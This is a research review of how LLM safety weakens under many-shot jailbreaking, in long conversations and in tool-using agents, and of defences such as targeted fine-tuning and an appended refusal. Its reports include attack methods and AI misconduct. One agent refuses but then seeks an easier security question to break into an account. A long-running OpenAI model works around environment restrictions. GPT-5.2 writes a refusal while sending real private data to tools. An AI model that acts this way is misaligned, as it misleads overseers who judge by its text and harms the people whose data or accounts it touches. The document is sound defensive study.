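Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test questions, $P$ is the probability of the harmful reply and $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ is the negative log-likelihood after one example, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the negative log-likelihood falls as examples are added. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line, with $C$ setting its height and $\alpha$ its steepness.

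The full formula adds a constant $K$, a floor below which the negative log-likelihood never falls. Such a floor is plausible because even a model certain to comply could word its answer in many ways. The formula is undefined at $n=0$, although the paper uses the starting level to measure behaviour without examples. A variant in the appendix replaces $n$ with $1+n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant, and fits better when there are few examples.

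Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples and had a higher $\alpha$. Lower competence therefore can't explain this failure, since the models that learned better from examples also failed more easily.

#### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six ordinary question-answering and reasoning tests. They take this as some evidence that the same mechanism produces both effects. If so, it may be hard to remove the harmful effect without weakening useful in-context learning.

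They also show how a power law could arise in a simplified model. Suppose the model condenses each example $i$ into a vector $v_i$, and one component averages these vectors:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

The rest of the model calculates the probability of a harmful reply from $h_n$. With more examples, the average settles around a fixed value, and its random variation shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $f(h_n)$ is the probability of a harmful reply and $f_\infty$ is its limit, then

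$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)] = f_\infty + \frac{c}{n} + O(n^{-3/2}),$$

where $c$ depends on how much the examples vary and how sharply $f$ curves. The probability approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of $-1$. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work like this.

In-context learning may not be the whole explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that in open models, context length mattered more than whether the examples were harmful, although this effect appeared mainly when the prompt also contained an adversarial instruction.

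### Starting level and rate

Training can make harmful replies less likely by raising $C$ or by lowering $\alpha$. Suppose it multiplies $C$ by $k$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. If $n$ examples were enough to produce a given effect before training, the number needed afterwards, $n'$, satisfies

$$kC\,(n')^{-\alpha} = C\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n' = k^{1/\alpha}\,n.$$

With invented values of $C=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the negative log-likelihood after 64 examples is $8/\sqrt{64}=1$, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If training doubles $C$ to 16, reaching the same probability takes 256 examples, four times as many. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, doubling $C$ would multiply the number of examples needed by 16.

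That may be enough for a model whose context window can't hold that many examples, but windows are getting longer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, notes that they went from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models, a 250-fold increase. With the invented $\alpha$ of 0.5, $C$ would have to grow almost 16-fold to offset that. If training reduced $\alpha$ to zero, extra examples would have no effect at any length.

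In the Claude models, ordinary SFT and RLHF raised the starting level $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$ or significantly shift the floor $K$. One figure caption in the paper says that they lowered $C$, but the main text says they raised it. The reported fall in harmful replies when the prompt contained no examples also implies a rise.

Anil and colleagues then built more specific training data from prompts that each contained up to ten examples and ended with a harmless reply. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, and the set covered all eight combinations. Supervised training on this set again raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ largely unchanged in tests with up to 30 examples. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result in a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Anthropic concluded that such training only delayed the problem.

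The researchers doubted that raising $C$ would be a lasting solution, even with a limited context window, because other kinds of attack can lower it again. They did not rule out that a different sort of fine-tuning could work.

### Training on long prompts that end in a refusal

Meta reported more success in the same year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning data in which the model behaves safely after examples of unsafe behaviour. According to Meta, this data effectively neutralized the influence of such examples, even with 256 in the prompt, and had little or no impact on over-refusal.

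The text gives no rates for this claim, and the benchmarks are internal to Meta. The published comparison covers only the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta also had no test set of harmless prompts with many examples, so it did not measure over-refusal on them.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the smallest Llama 3.1 model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was still vulnerable, and then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 further examples. Some were long prompts in which an assistant repeatedly answered harmful questions or insulted the user, and the correct final reply was a refusal or a polite answer. Training adjusted the model only towards that final reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to protect the model's other abilities.

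The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, considered appropriate. Each row covers 100 prompts.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 48 | 56 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 48 | 71 | 99 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 28 | 79 | 96 |
| Insults | 48 | 4 | 100 |

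Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to change. On three of the four tests, further examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. On the first test, the negative log-likelihood still sloped slightly downward. Ackerman and Panickssery project that harmful replies would return on that test at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the length of the context they used.

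They attribute the different result to their training prompts, half of which used unfamiliar labels for the speakers instead of the model's own role markers. They report that the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without those prompts.

The length of the training prompts may also matter. The Anthropic team trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30, so much of its test used prompts longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48. Their test shows that the refusals carried over to harmful questions from new sources, but it did not include prompts longer than those in training. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a single exponent described the Claude results across the test range, which suggests that the slope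 persisted even at lengths covered in training.

The two studies also used different models, and an 8-billion-parameter model may learn less from its context. It would help to train versions of one model on prompts of several maximum lengths, with and without the unfamiliar labels, and test each version on prompts far longer than those it was trained on. The long-context safety dataset by Huang and colleagues, whose tasks include a series of harmful dialogues, does not isolate these factors.

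#### The cost to legitimate in-context learning

A model could resist harmful examples by ignoring all examples, which would make it much less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this by having the model work out, from up to 64 examples, how to turn strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is encouraging, but the task is narrow and somewhat like the number puzzles in the training data. Fine-tuning might have more effect on a model's ability to learn a company's preferred tone from fifty sample letters, because that also requires the model to copy how an assistant behaves.

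Other results were mixed. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that looked dangerous than the original did, and it still refused harmful requests. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was 7.73, within the margin of error of the original's 7.85. But after long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies. In cases drawn from real chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 22%. The researchers noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce this change in style.

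After targeted supervised training in the earlier work on Claude, harmless examples no longer made harmless replies more likely, which looks like a more serious side effect. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned what those replies look like, which would leave nothing for the examples to add. They did not report whether the trained model could still learn an unrelated task from its context.

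### Adding one refusal at the end

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input. In one test with 205 examples, Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals before the prompt, which reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how these warnings affected ordinary use.

SafeEnd, the method in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses only one example. It adds the same short exchange, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after every user request. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, when many harmful examples came before the request.

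| Model | Without the added refusal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The exact size of the reduction is uncertain for the two open models, Llama and Qwen. The paper's main results give their undefended rates for 32 examples, but a later passage gives the same rates for 64 examples with Llama and 256 with Qwen. With the added refusal, the rate stayed at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 examples.

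The position of the refusal mattered a great deal. In Llama, the rate was 58.0% with a refusal at the start of the context and 42.5% with the same refusal in the middle. The weak effect of refusals placed before the prompt in the Claude test fits this pattern.

The method also had little effect on ordinary performance. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On OKTest, a set of everyday questions, Qwen's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on two long-context benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 points.

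None of these tests directly measures whether a model can still learn a new task from examples. A good test would be a prompt with fifty sample customer-service replies, because the added refusal would be the most recent example of how the assistant answers.

### Does reading examples amount to training?

Chen and colleagues chose their method because of a theory that in-context learning is a kind of implicit optimization. Earlier mathematical work showed that simplified attention layers can carry out something like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. Other work showed that the effect of a context on part of a model can be written as a small temporary change to its weights. Chen and colleagues argue that putting $N$ harmful examples in the prompt therefore resembles briefly fine-tuning the model on them.

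Let $Z(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a request $x$, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the training loss on harmful example $i$, which is low when the model would give that example's answer. If the context acts like a small training step of size $\eta$, the representation shifts by approximately

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i.$$

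Each term describes how a training step on one example would move the representation. A refusal in the context should then move it in the opposite direction from a harmful example. To explain how one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples, Chen and colleagues propose that safety training has grouped refusals in a compact region of the model's representations, so a single refusal produces a large, focused shift.

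Their direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the two directions in which each model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts varied most. They then tracked a fixed harmful request as the number of harmful examples before it grew from 1 to 16. In both models, the request's representation moved steadily from the harmful group towards the harmless one.

This shows that the examples change how the models represent the request and that the change grows with the number of examples, but not that it matches the change fine-tuning would produce. The researchers define the representation after the examples as the result of a training step, so their derivation of the equivalence is circular. They did not report a direct test, which would fine-tune the model on the same examples and compare the two shifts. The formula also averages over the examples, so by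 itself it doesn't explain why more examples should have a stronger effect.

A further problem with the explanation of the defence is that, in models like Llama, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a refusal placed after the request cannot alter the representation of the request. It can influence only what comes later, including the reply. Chen and colleagues did not measure the restoring shift that their theory predicts, and they acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the architecture, of how models choose their output and of how developers aligned each model. A simpler possibility is that the model follows the most recent example, which would also explain why the refusal works best at the end. The defence could work well even if their explanation is wrong.

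### Newer models

The examples affected the large commercial models in these tests much less than the small open ones. Without the added refusal, the rate of harmful replies still rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. Developers have since replaced these models too.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give related results for more recent models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests, and behaviour similar to Opus 4.8's over several turns. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, text that a developer places at the start of the model's reply. With prefill, as with a set of examples, the model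 continues from words it did not write. These results don't measure how behaviour changes as examples accumulate, so it remains unclear whether newer training has lowered $\alpha$ or only raised $C$.

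## Long conversations and long agent runs

The prompts in the many-example studies contained assistant replies that the model had not written. In a long conversation, the earlier replies are usually its own. If $u_i$ is the user's message at turn $i$ and $a_i$ is the model's answer, the context at turn $t$ is

$$C_t=(u_1,a_1,u_2,a_2,\dots,u_{t-1},a_{t-1},u_t).$$

The model generates its answer $a_t$ from the context $C_t$, and $a_t$ then becomes part of $C_{t+1}$. A mistake at turn 3 therefore stays in the context for every later turn, which can't happen when the whole task arrives in one long prompt.

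The user's purpose can also emerge over several messages that would each look harmless alone. Instructions from the first turn get further away as the conversation continues, and they may disappear if the software shortens the history to save space. Agent runs are much the same, except that tool results replace most of the user's messages.

Safety tests can be much shorter than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes multi-turn test conversations with an average of three turns.

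### OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

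OpenAI made the statement just after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025) reports. It concerns people in distress who use ChatGPT, and doesn't cover agents or harmful requests in general. OpenAI didn't say how often the safety controls fail or how long a conversation runs before the problem begins. The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, because the context changes during a conversation but the model's weights don't.

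OpenAI has since changed both the product and the model. By October 2025, it was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It had also built a test from realistic long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. Because of how the test conversations were chosen, this figure doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

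A later update trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These tests were again deliberately difficult. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after the update, or say whether the improvements are relative increases or percentage points. The earlier model gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases if the 50% is relative, and in at most half if it means percentage points.

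### The same task in one message or several

OpenAI's figures don't show why longer conversations cause trouble. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison using ordinary tasks. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each one into pieces. They then gave 15 models the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in a single message, or one piece per turn.

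Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived turn by turn. When models received the pieces together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to give a full answer before they had the necessary information, and then relied too heavily on it when more arrived.

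Repeating all the pieces of the instruction in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 59.1 when it came turn by turn, and 76.6 after the repetition. The final message contained everything the model needed, so forgetting can't easily explain the remaining loss. The model's own earlier wrong answers are a more likely cause.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. They separate the two steps as

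$$P(R\mid C_t)=\sum_{I}P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C_t),$$

where $R$ is the response and $I$ is the user's intent. In their view, the first factor stays fairly stable and the second gets worse, partly because the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. They conclude that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, since the context leaves the intent ambiguous.

That conclusion seems too strong. By the last turn, the user has supplied the same information as the list version, which models handle well. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also narrowed the gap through training. In their paper, *Found in Conversation*, a model that sees the whole task in one message acts as teacher to a copy of itself that receives the task over several turns. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance this way.

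These tasks were all harmless, but refusing a request spread over several messages requires the same skill of working out what the messages mean together.

### Refusal by turn number

The evidence on refusal itself is more mixed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports that single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates on AgentHarm differed by an average of about six percentage points across eight models, in no consistent direction. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users clarified their requests after the first answer, and conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with harmfulness scores similar to those of conversations that began with partial help. The first-turn refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the whole conversation.

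Models can also start refusing too often as a conversation goes on. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that were harmless within it. Four models complied less often as the conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from just under 40% to 27%.

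The decline in later turns was steeper than these figures suggest, because each is an average over all turns so far. If DeepSeek-R1 complied 70% of the time over the first 5 turns and 56% over all 20, its average for turns 6 to 20 was

$$\frac{20\times 56-5\times 70}{15}\approx 51\%.$$

But the number of turns may not be the cause. The models received the scenario only at the first turn, and after that they saw the current prompt and at most their four latest replies. Many of the prompts would be unsafe outside their scenario, so a model without the scenario in its context may have had good reason to refuse. Later turns also used different prompts that could have been harder. The experiment is stronger evidence that losing the background to a request changes refusals than that long conversations make models more cautious.

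### Drift away from the assistant persona

Pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Persona drift is a gradual move away from that default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other.

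In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, while the models played up to 275 characters. They then subtracted the average activations for those characters from the average for the default assistant to get a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. The further a model's activations lie along this axis, the more assistant-like its current persona is.

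The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Length alone therefore doesn't cause the drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. In one case, Qwen began a conversation by playing a character who supplied illegal information, but ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant persona. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. A long conversation may still lead to messages that cause drift, since what the user writes depends partly on the earlier replies.

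To test whether drift matters for safety, the researchers asked a model to play a role in the first turn and gave it a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The evidence for longer conversations consists of case studies, including one in which Llama failed to recognize that a simulated user was in crisis.

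Developers can limit drift while the model runs. If $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\tau$ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

This leaves $h$ unchanged when it is already assistant-like enough and otherwise raises it to the minimum. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did not test leading commercial models or models trained to reason, and their users were mostly simulated.

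### Instructions that recede

Deployers often put their own rules in the context, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. To follow these rules, a model must still apply them many turns later.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with 12 models investigating a fault in a web application. At turn 2, each model read a file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every response and five prohibiting something. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number.

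The model's own replies may help explain the difference. Each reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points gives little sign that a rule forbids them. Once the model uses bullet points, its context contains an example of breaking the rule. Gamage attributes the decline to the rules receiving less of the model's attention as text accumulates. Failures rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns made almost no difference. But in the two models tested with a control for length, at least 62% of the effect of adding tool definitions came from their content. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke the rules, so the decline isn't inevitable. Gamage also chose formatting rules because safety training doesn't cover them, so the rates may not apply to safety rules.

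*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow actual safety rules, such as a requirement to get approval before deleting email. In each of its 103 scenarios, an agent receives a task and a rule, does other harmless work, and then resumes the task. Each scenario had a short and a long history, and the user either restated the rule at the end or didn't. The table shows how often, in percent, agents completed the task but broke the rule.

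| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5 had trouble only when a long history was combined with a rule that wasn't repeated. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than these models can read, spread over 56 to 160 turns. A general reminder in the prompt reduced Qwen3.5-4B's failure rate only from 31.1% to 28.0%, while software that found the relevant rule and restated it reduced the rate to 4.3%. The model could follow the rule but often didn't connect it with the resumed task.

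#### When a summary drops the rule

Many agents also compact their history by having a model replace older turns with a short summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, some unrelated work and then a request that broke the rule. None of them violated the rule with the full history in context, but after compaction they violated it in 30% of runs. A check on five of the models also included attempts to make the summary omit the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

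Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data. Compaction can remove instructions from the context but doesn't change the weights, where safety training is stored, so it mainly affects the deployer's own rules. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT might abandon a behaviour that OpenAI had trained into it.

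The absence of violations with full histories seems to conflict with the results from Shen and colleagues, but the difference in tasks may explain this. Chen's final request was directly for the forbidden action, which probably makes the rule easier to recall than a request to continue earlier work. Copying the rule back into the context after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

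### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions during limited use inside the company, and that existing evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. It then restored limited access.

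In some incidents, the model worked around restrictions on its computing environment. Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles, so some of their apparent safety may have come from giving up sooner. In one case, the model followed a task's public instructions instead of the user's conflicting ones. In another, it took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome the company would not have approved.

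OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A model it trained to remember them better stayed aligned for longer. This is direct evidence that safety over long runs depends partly on a skill that short safety examples don't exercise. However, OpenAI published no figures for the memory loss, the amount of training or the improvement. It also gave no figures to support its claim that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

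OpenAI also replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" misaligned actions. It again gave no number, and it judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. Because it had changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, that result doesn't show how much the memory training contributed.

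Long runs would produce more failures even if a model were equally careful at every step. Shen and colleagues show that if each of $n$ risky steps has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of a violation, given none so far, then

$$P(\text{at least one violation})\ge 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With a hypothetical $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the agent would pass a test with one risky step 99% of the time. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one violation would be at least 63%.

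### Forgetting, imitation and harm across steps

If a model has forgotten a rule, restating the rule should restore the right behaviour, as it did for GPT-5.5 in the experiment with resumed tasks. Training data for this problem would be long runs in which a rule appears once near the start, unrelated work follows, and the correct action depends on the rule. Some runs should include rules that the user has since withdrawn or that don't apply to the new task, so that the model doesn't learn to follow every old instruction. Models that write summaries need examples of summaries that keep the rules still in force.

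Testing for imitation requires a different experiment, one that keeps the user's messages but replaces the model's bad replies with good ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did roughly the reverse in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents kept to their goal under pressure when they worked from their own context, but often abandoned it when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) also link drift to a tendency to copy patterns that increases as the context gets longer. A model that has agreed with a user ten times may likewise agree again because it is copying its earlier replies.

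To counter imitation, the training data should contain histories with the model's own mistakes, followed by a reply that corrects them. As in Ackerman and Panickssery's work, training should target only that reply, or the model would also learn the mistakes. Transcripts without mistakes would not help much, because they give the model nothing to recover from.

When harm is visible only across steps, developers would need to label whole conversations and runs by their outcome, including ones in which every step looks acceptable. Reminders and cleaner replies would not be enough, because the model may remember every instruction and have made no earlier mistake, yet fail to recognize the combined effect of the steps. The method from *Found in Conversation* might also work for refusals, by training the model to respond to a harmful request that arrives in pieces as it would if the request came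 in one message. The data would also need harmless sequences that share most of their steps with the harmful ones. Otherwise, the model might learn to refuse more often as a conversation gets longer.

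## Refusal when the model has tools

A model with tools can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. It may transfer money or delete a file while its text looks innocent or even contains a refusal. Researchers therefore have to check what the model does as well as what it writes to find out whether refusal in chat carries over to tool use.

### The browser-agent study

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* tested browser agents on 100 harmful tasks. In 47 of them, the agent had to write harmful content and send or publish it. In the other 53, the harm came from the agent's actions on a website, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Each task also had a chat version. For example, the chat version might ask for a plan, and the browser version might ask the agent to email that plan to someone. The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks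 and ran the rest on the open web or on sites with no real users.

The eight models date from 2024. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% as an agent, but the other six attempted only 10% to 25%. The paper also reports 98% for GPT-4o, but that figure measures resistance to attack because people had rewritten the requests to get past its refusals.

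Each agent first had to complete ten harmless tasks, which showed that it could operate the browser. A long web page placed before the chat request made only Gemini 1.5 noticeably less safe, and giving the models dummy tools made little difference. The researchers suspected that safety training had covered short chats and simple function calls but not full agent contexts.

Some agents apologized, declined and then carried on with the task. In one run, an agent based on o1-preview repeatedly refused to help break into an account, then clicked on the security question to see if it could choose an easier one.

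### Written refusals and forbidden calls

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked for things the models should not retrieve, such as patients' records. Two of the seven harmful scenarios in each field were plain requests, and the other five used known jailbreak techniques. If $F(x)$ is the set of forbidden tool calls that a model attempts in run $x$, the benchmark records a gap when

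$$\text{the final text refuses and reveals no personal data, but } F(x)\neq\varnothing.$$

The system prompt came in three versions: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that each action was authorized, and one that urged it to use tools freely. Even when told to check authorization, the six models produced 219 gaps in roughly 4,500 harmful runs, or about 5%.

The rate of forbidden calls is higher when measured as a share of written refusals. With the safety prompt, it ranged from 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 31.3% (DeepSeek V3.2). With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3%), and anyone monitoring only its text would have thought those 211 runs were safe.

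In some cases with a gap, the model may have acted first and refused afterwards. The benchmark scores the text that follows the last tool call, so a model might look up some records and then decline to pass them on because they are private. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation, because a real query would already have reached the database. They also note that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But a model that looked up records once and then declined to share them would also make exactly one call.

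The table shows the percentage of harmful runs in which each model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Claude's lead comes mostly from using fewer tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share was only 11% to 24% for every model, partly because the scoring counted any call to a data-retrieval tool as forbidden in four of the six fields. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the third prompt has a similar explanation, since the share of its runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%.

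The benchmark has no condition without tools, so it can't show that tools made the models refuse less. It does show that a model's written refusal may not match what the model did. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values into the tool call.

### The same requests with and without tools

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented in 2026, compares direct harmful requests with requests that express the same aim through tools, a comparison that GAP lacks. It uses 1,040 such pairs across 13 categories of harm. Refusal fell from 85.2% for direct requests to 45.0% for tool requests for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

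A paired design can count changes in both directions. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the direct request, $c$ the number in which it refuses only the tool version, and $n$ the total, then the fall in the refusal rate is

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-OSS-20b, a fall of 40.2 percentage points over 1,040 pairs means $b$ exceeds $c$ by about 418. Random variation between two runs would tend to add equally to $b$ and $c$, so it can't easily explain a difference that large.

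*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The researchers wrote each request for plain chat, for ordinary tool use and for tool use under added pressure. They then applied 20 fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or included a false claim of authorization. The table gives percentages for harmful requests in chat and with ordinary tool prompts.

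| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

Neither model size nor the chat refusal rate predicts the last column. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen went on to make an unsafe call more than twice as often. Adding pressure to the request had less effect than the tool setting. It left the last column unchanged for two models and slightly lower for Gemma. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the rate for all five models. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

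The last column counts only changes from refusal to compliance, which is $b$ without $c$. Some requests would change this way even between two chat versions with slightly different wording, and a fair comparison would subtract those. The first two columns are also less alarming for some models. Command R failed to refuse 33.3% of harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call for only 11.2% of them with tools. Gemma's rates were 36.7% and 17.2%, and Mistral's were 56.5% and 35.4%.

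That doesn't mean tools made these three models safer. A run without an unsafe call may still contain harmful text, and some models call tools less often than others even when the request is harmless. Command R called a tool for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. When Command R did call a tool for a harmful request, the call was always unsafe.

#### Scoring the same thing twice

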